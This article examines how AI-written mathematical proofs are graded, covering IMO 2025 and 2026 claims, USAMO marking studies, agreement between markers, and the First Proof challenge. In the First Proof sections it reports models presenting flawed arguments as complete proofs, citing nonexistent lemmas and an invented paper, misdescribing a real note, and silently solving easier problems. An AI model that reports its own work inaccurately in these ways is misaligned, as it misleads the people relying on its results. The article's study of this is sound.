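Both companies published their solutions. One reader, commenting on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, went through both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 and thought they would most likely all get 7. The reader wrote that OpenAI's proof of problem 4 spent a long time "talking its way around in circles", but believed it was valid. This informal check of three problems can't replace coordination, but it is evidence that OpenAI's panel had not simply been generous.

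We also learn less about the models from the two equal scores than we might have in another year. Chen found the first five problems unusually accessible and the sixth, which asks for the smallest number of tiles, extremely hard. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Without problems of intermediate difficulty, the contest couldn't show how far the new models had advanced.

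### What "officially graded" meant

OpenAI announced its result soon after the closing ceremony on Saturday, and DeepMind followed on Monday. In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), a volunteer who had helped to set and grade the problems, complained that one company had posted its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals, and that the students deserved the attention to themselves for much longer. At the dinner afterwards, employees of another AI company approached graders with laptops and asked them to mark solutions on the spot.

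Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company had waited because the IMO Board had asked all AI laboratories to do so. In remarks quoted by The Sizzle, he said the Board wanted independent experts to verify the results and the students to receive their acclaim first. OpenAI claimed that it had permission to publish on Saturday. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI was outside the official process and may have received a different request, but it remains unclear what the organisers had asked of everyone.

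The graders had a more serious objection to the marking itself. The coordinator sragavan99 called claims of "officially graded" solutions "misrepresentations at best", because asking a few coordinators to check a proof is very different from submitting it through a channel that all the officials have endorsed. Another coordinator wrote in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that official marks depend on the confidential marking schemes, what leaders say about their students' work, and discussion with other coordinators and the problem captain, all of which a quick check at a party leaves out. This coordinator added that no formal agreement governed AI participation and that no one had set out what official certification would involve. Without such an agreement, a company could keep quiet about a bad result, whereas students' marks are published even when they score zero.

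It is unclear how much of this applies to DeepMind. Dolinar's statement is much stronger evidence than a coordinator's opinion at a party, and he wouldn't normally confirm a score without reason to trust it. But he didn't specify who marked the solutions, whether several coordinators discussed them, or who filled the role that leaders have for students. Those details would matter most for an incomplete proof worth perhaps 3 or 4 points. DeepMind claimed full marks for five complete proofs and nothing for the sixth problem, so the markers had little to negotiate unless they found a gap.

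Both graders objected to companies claiming the authority of a procedure that the companies had followed only in part, but neither said that any of the proofs was wrong. For the future, sragavan99 asked that an arbiter outside the companies set and publish the conditions.

### Attempts, hints and computing power

The mark on a proof doesn't show how many failed attempts came before it. Riehl pointed out that models often generate several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest. She compared this to a group of students who work separately and hand in only the best solution.

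The effect can be large. Suppose a system has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If it makes 32 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97.

A system that makes many attempts at a problem and can recognise a correct solution will nearly always earn full marks, even on a problem it usually gets wrong, while a student of the same ability would nearly always fail.

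The comparison with a group of students isn't exact, though. Contestants also try several ideas on scrap paper and abandon most of them, and nobody thinks that unfair. Choosing the one sound proof among 32 plausible ones is also a mathematical skill, and a model without it would gain little from the extra attempts. The strongest part of the objection is about scale. In each session a student works alone for four and a half hours, while a company can run a thousand copies of a model for the same time and use 4,500 hours of computation without breaking the time limit.

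DeepMind disclosed that its model explored and combined possible solutions in parallel, but did not say how many. It also said that the model had access to a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and that its instructions included "general hints and tips" for IMO problems. Brown said that OpenAI had collected high-quality mathematical data for training, but that during the test its model used no tools and looked nothing up in a stored collection. In the Lean community's discussion of these statements, Junyan Xu observed that it was still impossible to tell from the session times how much computing power either company had used.

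Commenters on the coordinator's post noted that other people had used the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems after adding hints such as "Let's proceed by induction" to the prompt. Even a short hint like this can matter, because choosing the method is often a good part of solving an olympiad problem. The evaluation project MathArena separately tested public models on the same contest without such hints, and none reached a medal.

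The organisers did not vouch for the companies' test conditions. Dolinar said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the computing power used, any human involvement and whether anyone could reproduce the results. DeepMind similarly noted at the bottom of its announcement that the IMO had confirmed that the answers were complete and correct, but had not reviewed the system or the process behind them.

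This division of labour is reasonable, because a coordinator can check a finished proof without knowing anything about the model's hardware. But comparing the model with students requires that information, and only the companies had it. Five correct proofs are good evidence that a system can produce such proofs under some conditions. Calling the result a "gold medal" also suggests that those conditions were comparable to a student's, and the public had to rely on the companies for that.

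### The perfect scores in Shanghai

In July 2026, two Chinese companies claimed full marks on that year's problems. Xiaohongshu, the social media company known in English as RedNote, said its model dots-note-3.0 had scored 42 points, and Huawei reported the same score for a system called Celia. Seven of the 666 human contestants earned a perfect score.

Huawei and Xiaohongshu both said that they received the problems only after the students had finished, and that they had to submit their answers within a time limit, according to Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*, Xiaohongshu also said that it had prohibited human intervention during the test and sent the solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. It added that no language model had previously achieved a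 perfect score under the contest's official judging process. The news reports do not identify who marked Huawei's solutions.

Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported the 42 points as fact without saying who marked the solutions. But the claim of official grading comes from Xiaohongshu, and the reports of both companies' results contain no confirmation from the organisers like the one Dolinar gave in 2025, so it is unclear whether the IMO confirmed either score. This is no reason to think the solutions were wrong. Xiaohongshu's claim is specific enough for the organisers to confirm or deny, and it would be strange to invent it so soon after the event.

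The regulations for the 2026 contest allow deputy leaders to sit the exam without counting as contestants but don't mention AI systems, so any arrangement with the companies must have been separate. sragavan99 had asked for public rules and an outside arbiter a year earlier, but the published regulations included neither.

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, tested AI models on the 2026 problems. He reported on LinkedIn that four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, had each scored a perfect 42, and concluded that AI had "moved well past IMO math". The Standard's report doesn't identify who marked the solutions or what scheme they used. A model could have lost several points in coordination for a single gap that this marking missed, so the perfect scores depend heavily on how carefully someone read the 24 proofs.

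## How consistently experts mark AI-written proofs

IMO coordinators keep their marking schemes and discussions private, so outsiders can't tell how often two of them would give an AI solution the same mark. Since 2025, research groups have recruited former olympiad contestants to mark large numbers of AI proofs and have published their methods and results. In one project with more than 5,000 proofs, two people who read the same proof disagreed almost one time in ten about whether it was correct.

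### The 2025 US olympiad and later contests

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six problems worth seven points each, like the IMO. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began testing AI models on the 2025 problems within hours of their release. They eventually tested eleven models, each of which attempted every problem four times, for a total of 264 solutions. The four markers had all been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the previous year, then each marked three of the six new problems, so two people read every solution.

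The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30 per cent. Seven of the eleven models averaged 2 points or less, and only one of those seven models' 168 solutions earned full marks. The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. Human contestants usually know whether they have succeeded, so markers can often get a hint from a student's script that they couldn't get from these solutions.

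Those scores are now badly out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the team behind MathArena, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2 per cent on the 2026 USAMO, or 165 of the 168 points available over four attempts. It puts the best score a year earlier at just under 5 per cent, but this leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25 per cent and which Petrov and colleagues describe as available before the 2025 problems came out.

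MathArena has used human markers for proofs from the start, because automated marking on a large scale "remains an open problem" (*MathArena*, 2025). It has also submitted AI solutions to contests' own juries. At the 2025 Putnam competition for American undergraduates, the official jury gave a system built on a DeepSeek model 86 per cent, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

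### Writing a marking scheme for AI answers

The USAMO publishes no standard solutions or marking schemes, so Petrov and colleagues' markers wrote their own from solutions on the Art of Problem Solving forum, after checking that these were correct. The first problem concerns the digits of nᵏ in base 2n, where n is odd. Contestants have to show that, for any k and d, all the digits are greater than d once n is large enough. When k = 2,

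n² = ((n − 1)/2) · 2n + n,

so the digits are (n − 1)/2 and n, and both are greater than d when n > 2d + 1. For general k, the scheme gives one point for a formula for each digit, three for rewriting it in a form that is easy to bound, two for the bound and one for choosing n large enough. A solution loses the last point if it doesn't prove that nᵏ has at most k digits.

When a solution took a route that the marking guidelines had not anticipated, markers had to decide what its steps were worth. For *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote or collected 60 olympiad-style problems and had experts mark AI models' answers. The guidelines suggest 7 points for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for real progress and 0 for anything less, but markers could give any whole number. One model solved a geometry problem by such a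 route. Its key lemma was false as stated because the model had left out the condition that a certain line segment keeps a fixed slope. With that condition, the lemma was easy to prove, and the rest of the solution was complete. The human marker gave the solution 6, while the team's automatic grader gave it 0. Both identified the error, but only the human recognised that it was easy to fix.

For the 2026 USAMO, MathArena had Gemini 3.1 Pro draft the marking schemes from reference solutions. Some drafts were too rigid to allow minor variations of valid approaches, and the team rewrote most of them. Even then, small details of wording misled the AI judges that gave the first marks.

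*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) gave no partial credit. Over four weeks, 13 markers labelled 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems as correct or incorrect, and judged 43 per cent of the proofs correct. This simplifies the decision but makes the boundary between correct and incorrect more important, so the instructions had to define how many omissions a correct proof may contain. Four experienced markers tested a draft of the instructions on about 300 proofs before the main work began. Markers could also abstain or record that they were uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3 per cent of the proofs.

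The pass mark varies between studies. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) reused another set of DeepMind's marks and counted only a 7 as correct, then repeated the analysis counting a 6 as a pass too. A solution marked 6, like the geometry one above, would pass only under the second rule.

### Hidden names and second markers

A marker who expects a model to do well may read its vague steps generously. Petrov and colleagues therefore removed the models' names and preliminary reasoning, and gave the markers PDF files. But they did not fully anonymise the solutions from five models added after the first round of marking, including the four that scored highest. Markers can also recognise a model by its style. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, sometimes put an entire proof inside the box meant for a final answer. In 2026 MathArena had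 a language model rewrite every proof in a standard format. Because rewriting could also fix or damage an argument, the team checked by hand that the language model had followed its instructions.

Not all of the official juries that marked AI solutions for MathArena were told that AI had written them. The Putnam markers knew this, but not which AI systems had produced the solutions. The organisers of the Miklós Schweitzer competition, another contest for university students, told their markers nothing about AI, to avoid bias.

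When two people mark a proof, the second may find an error the first missed, and comparing their marks shows how far to trust a single mark. Petrov and colleagues averaged the two marks. This works well when the markers differ by a point, but if one finds a fatal gap and gives 0 while the other gives 7, the average of 3.5 reflects neither marker's judgment. IMO coordinators have to discuss such a case until they settle on a mark.

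Dekoninck and colleagues had a second person mark about a tenth of the proofs in their study. A coordinator then checked whether each disagreement arose because someone had misunderstood the instructions, the instructions were unclear, or a marker had missed an error. Most came from missed errors, so the two markers usually shared the same standard, and better instructions could not have prevented these disagreements.

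For the 2026 USAMO, three language models first marked each solution. If their marks were close, the team took the lowest. Otherwise, each model saw all three assessments and marked again, and the team took the lowest of the new marks. People then reviewed every solution alongside the models' explanations. Many solutions to the two geometry problems ran to pages of algebra, and for these the reviewers assumed that the models had together found every issue. The review changed the totals for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 by one point each out of 168, and left GPT-5.4's total unchanged. *Beyond Benchmarks* presents this close match as evidence that the automated marking is accurate, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the reviewers had read the models' reasons before deciding.

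The Open Proof Corpus carried a similar risk. After several hundred proofs, its markers began to receive summaries from an AI model that pointed out possible gaps without giving a verdict. They found these very helpful. In this case the researchers tested for bias by comparing how often the markers agreed with the model's own verdicts before and after the summaries began, and found no significant difference.

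### Agreement beyond chance

In the Open Proof Corpus, two markers agreed on 90.4 per cent of the proofs that both had read. Whether that is impressive depends on how often they would have agreed by luck. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two markers would agree if each passed their usual share of proofs at random. A κ of 1 means they always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance would produce.

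Suppose two markers agree on 90 per cent of proofs and each passes 20 per cent. By chance they would both pass 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent and both fail 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent, so the expected agreement is 68 per cent, and

κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69.

Out of 100 proofs, both experts pass 15, both fail 75, and they split on 10. They agree on 90 per cent of all the proofs, but on only 60 per cent (15 of 25) of those that at least one of them passes. The lower figure is much less reassuring for someone who mainly wants to know which proofs to trust.

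Markers for the Open Proof Corpus passed 43 per cent of proofs. If that share also holds for the proofs with two markers, chance alone would produce about 51 per cent agreement, and κ is about 0.80. The same rate of agreement is therefore better evidence of careful marking here than in the example, because passes and fails were more evenly balanced.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly every proof is bad. Of the 168 solutions from the seven weakest models on the 2025 USAMO, only one earned full marks. Someone who denied full marks to every solution without reading any would have agreed with the real markers on 167 of the 168. The agreement expected by chance is also 167/168, so κ is zero.

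For marks from 0 to 7, unweighted κ is too strict because it treats a 6 against a 7 as the same disagreement as a 0 against a 7. Weighted versions count close marks as partial agreement. Luong and colleagues write that olympiad scores are "typically quite consistent across graders", partly because so few scripts earn middling marks. That is plausible, but they don't report an agreement rate for their own graders.

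### The same problems marked by two teams

Luong and colleagues included the six USAMO 2025 problems in their benchmark, so two teams have published marks for some of the same models on the same problems. The table gives the scores as percentages of the 42 available points.

| Model | Petrov and colleagues | Luong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 30.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.5% | 33.3% |
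| o3 | 21.7% | 52.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.0% | 23.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 came first of the four models in one study and last in the other. Some of the difference must come from the models, because the two teams marked different solutions. Petrov and colleagues averaged four attempts at each problem, while Luong and colleagues marked one, and the prompts and settings may also have differed. But Petrov and colleagues' markers gave DeepSeek-R1 full marks on the first problem in all four attempts, so bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the zero it got from Luong and colleagues. The cause could be how either team ran the model or marked its solutions. The teams could find out by marking each other's solutions. Until someone does that, a score from one panel is a less precise measure of a model's ability than its decimal places suggest.

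### Right answers with wrong proofs

Many contest problems ask for a number or a formula, which a computer can compare with the known answer without relying on a marker. This check shows that a solution with a wrong answer contains an error, but it can't detect a bad argument that reaches the right answer.

One of DeepMind's problems asks for all strictly increasing functions g that take every real value and satisfy

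g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x.

OpenAI's model o3 tried g(x) = ax + b. Comparing coefficients gives a² = a + 20 and ab = 0. The first equation gives a = 5 or a = −4. Since g is increasing, a = 5, so b = 0. The model then gave g(x) = 5x as the only solution. The answer is right, but o3 had considered only straight lines, so its solution would earn few or no points at the IMO.

A proof has to exclude every other function as well. First, g(0) = 0, because if g(c) = 0 then the equation gives g(0) = 20c, which is impossible for an increasing function unless c = 0. Applying g repeatedly to any nonzero number, forwards and backwards, gives a sequence in which each term equals the previous term plus 20 times the one before that, so the terms have the form A·5ⁿ + B·(−4)ⁿ. They must all have the same sign, since g is increasing and fixes 0. Going backwards, 5ⁿ shrinks faster than (−4)ⁿ, so the signs would eventually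 alternate unless B = 0. So B = 0, and g(x) = 5x.

To measure how often a correct answer comes with a flawed proof, Dekoninck and colleagues took contest problems with known answers, kept only the AI solutions that got them right, and had people mark the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar accuracy on final answers, but when the researchers also required a correct proof, Gemini's accuracy fell by 8 per cent and o3's by almost 30 per cent.

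The gap in scores is even larger in the DeepMind benchmark, where GPT-5 scored 65.6 per cent on 400 short-answer problems and 20.0 per cent on the 30 harder proof problems. Some of this gap reflects the difference in difficulty between the two sets of problems.

Final answers can also make a solution look worse than it is. On the fifth USAMO problem in 2025, the model QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues think this happened because it was trained to give a single boxed answer. QwQ had not proved the result either, and it earned no points.

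### Which way markers err

Dekoninck and colleagues used their agreement rate to estimate how often a single marker is wrong. Suppose that each marker makes a mistake with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²,

which gives p ≈ 5 per cent.

This calculation doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections. If markers made only false acceptances, they would disagree when one failed a wrong proof and the other passed it. Since they fail 57 per cent of proofs, the share a of wrong proofs that each marker passes would satisfy 2 × 0.57 × a = 0.096. Each marker would then pass about 8 per cent of wrong proofs, and about 12 per cent of the proofs they passed would be wrong. If markers made only false rejections, a similar calculation shows that each would fail about 11 per cent of correct proofs, and more than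 9 per cent of the proofs they failed would be correct. Both cases give the same agreement rate, but the coordinator found that most disagreements came from missed errors, which suggests that the truth is closer to the first.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. An error that one trained reader misses is probably subtle, so a second reader is more likely than usual to miss it too. If 3 per cent of the proofs contained a flaw that no marker could see, both markers would pass those proofs. The passes would count as agreements, so the 5 per cent estimate would not include them.

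The same difficulty affects comparisons between people and AI checkers. Dekoninck and colleagues called language models "human level judges" partly because GPT-5, taking a majority vote of five attempts, matched the human labels on 90.8 per cent of a test set. If 5 per cent of those labels are wrong, even a perfect judge would match only about 95 per cent of them. The score counts every disagreement as the model's error, although the label may be wrong.

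Lean could settle some of these cases, but in 2025 AI systems were much worse at formal proofs than at proofs in ordinary language. On a set of Putnam problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary-language proofs were correct almost 83 per cent of the time, while the best openly available formal prover solved less than 19 per cent of them. A formal proof of the same theorem also wouldn't show whether the ordinary-language argument was sound.

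MathArena avoids this problem in another test by asking models to prove false statements, which it makes by altering theorems from recent papers so that they contradict the originals. If the original theorem is correct, any proof of the altered version must be wrong, however convincing it looks. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 72 per cent on this test and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 16 per cent, so many such proofs are available. Researchers could mix some of them with ordinary scripts to measure directly how often human markers accept a false proof. To measure how often they reject correct proofs, researchers would need proofs already known to be correct, written so that markers could not tell them from the rest.

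## Fluent proofs with hidden errors, and why the usual warning signs fail

When two markers disagreed about a proof in the Open Proof Corpus, it was usually because one of them had missed an error. They were marking answers to contest problems, which have known solutions. Readers of research papers have no known solution to compare against and seldom have time to check every line. They rely on shortcuts learned from human-written proofs to decide where an argument might be wrong.

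### What readers do with a proof

In 2008 Keith Weber, who studies mathematics education, reported on watching eight mathematicians judge proofs and then interviewing them. They sometimes wrote out a proof of a doubtful step, but they also tested steps on examples. They read an argument differently depending on whether a student or a mathematician had written it. Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos later interviewed nine mathematicians about how they read published proofs. These mathematicians went through proofs line by line, but they also relied on colleagues who had already read a proof, or split it into parts and looked at how the parts fitted together.

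Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 undergraduates as they judged short proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians moved back and forth more between neighbouring lines, as a reader would when working out why one line follows from the last.

Even careful readers don't always reach the same verdict. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and the applied ones were more likely than the pure ones to accept it. It is easy to imagine an argument that would divide them. One way to find the integral of 1/t is to start from

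∫₁ˣ tᵏ dt = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1)

and let k approach −1. The right side approaches ln x, and the left side seems to approach the integral of 1/t. An applied mathematician may accept this at once, while a pure mathematician may want to know why one can take the limit inside the integral.

The participants who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. This makes sense, because someone who rejects a proof can usually point to a fault, while someone who accepts it has only failed to find one.

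Despite the 2013 result, mathematicians seem able to recognise an ordinary proof. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but strongly agreed that the typical proofs were valid. This suggests that they share standards for ordinary proofs, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they overlook a mistake in an argument that looks like a typical proof, as AI-written ones do.

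### Bad writing as a warning

In January 2008 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, how to decide in ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He ignored the author's reputation and considered only the text.

Several of his signs concern presentation. The authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting program for mathematics. They explain at length what every expert knows, write effusively about the consequences, don't build on earlier work, or promise a proof in the abstract but write "seems to work" by the end. Other signs concern the mathematics. The argument would also prove something false, it contradicts a known impossibility result, or its techniques look too weak for the problem. Aaronson warned that a paper can fail some of these tests and be right, or pass all ten and be wrong.

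The signs about presentation work because people who do mathematics badly usually write about it badly too. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terence Tao put it this way: a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer, and would "emphasize the wrong things". Good prose is therefore evidence of good mathematics, and Bayes' rule shows how much:

odds that the proof is right after reading = odds before × P(well written, if right) / P(well written, if wrong)

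Suppose, using invented figures, that one in four claimed proofs is right, so the odds are 1 to 3. If human authors write up 90 per cent of the right proofs well but only 30 per cent of the wrong ones, good writing is three times as common among the right proofs, and a well-written proof has even odds of being right. If a language model writes up 95 per cent of its proofs well, whether they are right or wrong, good writing leaves the odds at 1 to 3. A stronger model improves the odds before reading, because more of its proofs are right, but its prose still doesn't help the reader pick out the wrong ones.

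Tao's summary was that "AI has broken that signal", but the signal was imprecise even before AI. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, asked mathematicians to assess a single proof and found that they disagreed widely about its precision, intricacy, usefulness and beauty. In that survey, according to *As Thurston Says*, 112 mathematicians judged how well each of twenty adjectives fitted the proof, and their answers fell into three groups that had no significant connection with field or career stage. If experts can't agree on whether a proof is precise, an impression of precision can't be strong evidence that it is right. Well-written human proofs can also contain serious errors. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem, presented in 1993, had a significant flaw that a reviewer found and that took Wiles another year to repair.

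Where an error occurs also matters. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, Tao said that errors in AI proofs are often subtle, but "when you spot them, they're really stupid", and that no human would have made them. A reader who concentrates on the hard parts of a proof and skims the easy ones can miss such errors. Reading this way makes sense when the author is a competent person, who is unlikely to get the easy parts wrong.

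Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University found an error of this type in an AI proof about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces. The proof smoothed the surface near each corner and each edge separately and then joined the results. It chose neighbourhoods of the edges that didn't overlap those of the corners. But an edge ends at a corner, so any neighbourhood of the whole edge overlaps the neighbourhood of the corner. Abouzaid knew there must be a gap somewhere, because the proof contained no discussion of whether the separate choices were compatible, but he found the error only after a careful reading.

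### Errors that recur

Abouzaid's example comes from First Proof, a challenge in which eleven mathematicians posed ten questions from their own unpublished research. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* what went wrong when they tried the questions on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think in early February 2026. Their prompts asked for a LaTeX document that met the standards of rigour in the mathematical literature, so a wrong answer could pass Aaronson's first test as easily as a right one. Because AI companies have since released stronger models, the examples are a better guide to which errors readers should look for than to how often those errors now occur.

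One recurring error is to describe the hard step as standard. Paul Nelson of Aarhus University had asked whether a single function W works for every member of an infinite family of objects called representations. In the organisers' best attempt, ChatGPT found a suitable W. It then had to find, for each representation, a function V that makes a certain integral nonzero, which is the key point of the problem. ChatGPT tried to choose V so that the expression inside the integral had the same value wherever it wasn't zero, which would have made the integral nonzero. To justify this choice, it cited a "standard Howe-vector existence result", but the condition it attributed to this result never holds.

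The simplest case shows why the strategy fails. There the integral becomes what number theorists call a Gauss sum, and one of the smallest is

e^(2πi/3) − e^(4πi/3) = (−1 + i√3)/2 + (1 + i√3)/2 = i√3.

The total isn't zero, but the two terms differ, so one can't argue that they are all equal. A specialist would recognise this quickly, but someone outside the field would see a named result where proofs usually cite one.

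Sometimes the cited work exists but doesn't contain what the model claims. In answering a question by Martin Hairer, ChatGPT quoted a note from his website and claimed that it gave a detailed proof. The note contained only a very short sketch, with far less detail than a journal would expect. In answers to Andrew Blumberg's question, models cited nonexistent lemmas from a well-known paper and in one case invented an entire paper. An invented paper is fairly easy to detect by searching for it. The false claim about Hairer's note is harder to detect because the note is real and on the right subject, so a reader has to open it to discover the problem. Nature reported that models in the second round of First Proof, later in 2026, still hallucinated even when told explicitly to check their references.

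A model may also drop a condition that a theorem needs. Shmuel Weinberger of the University of Chicago had asked a question about groups and higher-dimensional surfaces. Some AI attempts to answer it relied on the rule that a space covering another one twice has twice its Euler characteristic. For a surface divided into polygons, the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. A cube's surface has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Treating its opposite points as the same point produces a new surface that the cube's surface covers twice. Each count is halved, which gives 4 − 6 + 3 = 1. The rule always holds for spaces made of finitely many pieces, but the AI attempts applied it to infinite spaces, for which the Euler characteristic needs a different definition and the rule can fail. Weinberger described a space that covers another one twice although both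 have Euler characteristic 1.

Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, takes apart a similar error in an answer to the same question by Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent. Aletheia had two spaces, X and Y, with X covering Y twice. It argued correctly that a certain quantity L is either 1 or −1, and also that

χ(Y) = ½(χ(X) + L),

where χ is a version of the Euler characteristic suited to infinite spaces. Then it stated that χ(X) = 2χ(Y). Putting this into the formula gives L = 0, which contradicts the first result, and Aletheia presented the contradiction as its proof. The contradiction came from the false rule. Aletheia had stated that rule with a list of technical conditions, much as a textbook states a theorem, and a reader who knows the finite version could easily nod it through.

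Models also sometimes solve an easier problem than the one they were given. Nelson's question asks for a single W that works for every representation, but in some attempts W depended on the representation. The solution to this easier problem is well known. Only some of the answers mentioned the change.

Lauren Williams of Harvard University had asked for a random process that settles into a particular distribution, and had ruled out using the polynomials that define the distribution to set the process's rules. The models' best answer was the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which works for any distribution because it uses the target probabilities to set the rules, as Williams had ruled out. For example, to spend two-thirds of its time in state A and one-third in state B, the process always moves from B to A but moves from A to B only half the time. Some answers replaced the forbidden polynomials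 with an equivalent formula, which made the shortcut harder to recognise. Others used a related family of polynomials for which Williams and two colleagues had already solved the problem.

The models did not always present a failed attempt as a proof. Daniel Spielman of Yale University reported that ChatGPT said it could not answer his question and gave a correct partial result instead. Gemini produced a purported proof, but after some correct statements it explained only vaguely how to finish.

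### The attempt that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and published its attempts at midnight Pacific time on 14 February 2026, around the time the organisers released their answers. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that, based on expert feedback, at least six solutions had a high chance of being correct (numbers 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, as quoted by The Sociable). Number 2 was Nelson's question about W. On the same day, Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reported that mathematicians had already pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six.

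Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed only five. The company now believed its attempt at question 2 was incorrect, citing the organisers' commentary and "further community analysis". It didn't describe the flaw or name anyone who had found it.

The organisers' commentary doesn't settle the matter either. Nelson was writing about the ChatGPT 5.2 Pro attempt from the organisers' own tests, which made the impossible choice of V. Anyone who had read his comments would have known to look hard at the same integral in OpenAI's proof. OpenAI's proof may well have failed there too, since this is the central difficulty of the problem, but that is a guess. Sun later included it in a test set as a recognised example of a flawed proof, alongside OpenAI's proofs of questions 4 and 6, which he describes as correct by consensus.

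How OpenAI prepared its attempts helps explain how a wrong one could get through. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful, and asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented. They also passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT "for verification, formatting, and style". For some questions, they chose the best of several attempts by human judgement. OpenAI disclosed all this and said the process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation would require.

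Each of these steps can improve the mathematics, but each can also make a proof's appearance a less reliable sign that it is right. If ChatGPT polishes the style, the style is no longer evidence about the other model's reasoning. If people choose the most convincing of several attempts, they discard those with errors they can see and may keep one with an error they missed. A commenter on Aaronson's post had suggested being sceptical of papers that don't thank an expert or two for looking at a draft, but OpenAI's attempt would have passed that test too.

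The company corrected its verdict quickly, but the circumstances favoured a correction. A correct solution and expert comments on where another attempt had failed were available almost at once, and many people were reading the submissions. When a problem is still open, reviewers have no known solution to compare with a proposed proof.

### Do experts miss more errors in AI prose?

Tao's remarks and the First Proof cases make it plausible that errors are missed more often in AI proofs than in human ones, but they don't measure the difference. The Open Proof Corpus contains only AI proofs, so it can't be used to compare the two.

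*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* describes a study in which nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments, which the researchers attributed either to fellow mathematicians or to undergraduates. The participants judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. This supports Weber's observation that readers adjust to who they think wrote a proof. But the supposed authors were all human, and interviews with nine people can't give a reliable rate of missed errors.

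AI systems may differ from people in the mistakes they make as well as in how they write, so a direct test would have to separate the two. Researchers could plant the same errors in a set of human-written proofs, have a model rewrite half of them without changing the mathematics, and give the original and rewritten proofs to different experts without saying which were rewritten. If the experts missed more errors in the rewritten proofs, the prose would be the likely cause.

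In First Proof, however, mathematicians read answers to their own questions, and polished prose doesn't seem to have misled them much. Abouzaid knew there was a gap before he found it. Nikhil Srivastava of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote of one attempt that a sequence of steps "did not make sense to me".

People without that knowledge were much worse off. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* described contestants who didn't know what to do with their models' confident claims. Williams estimated that a model will come up with a solution 90 per cent of the time and "sound confident about it". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto looked over many of the proofs in circulation that week and found them largely bogus, though a few seemed possibly correct. Losing style as a signal of correctness probably matters most for readers like these contestants,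 who have few other ways to judge a proof.

### Reading for content

Aaronson's mathematical signs don't depend on how well the author writes, and First Proof uses several of them. Srivastava's question concerned an inequality for polynomials whose roots are all real, and the inequality is false for polynomials in general. ChatGPT's attempt never used the fact that the roots are real. If its strategy had worked, it would also have proved the false general statement, so Srivastava could rule it out without locating every mistake. Weinberger used a similar argument for his own question. Several AI proofs used only two properties of the spaces involved, and he pointed to known examples that have both properties but for which the conclusion fails, so no proof that uses only those two properties can succeed.

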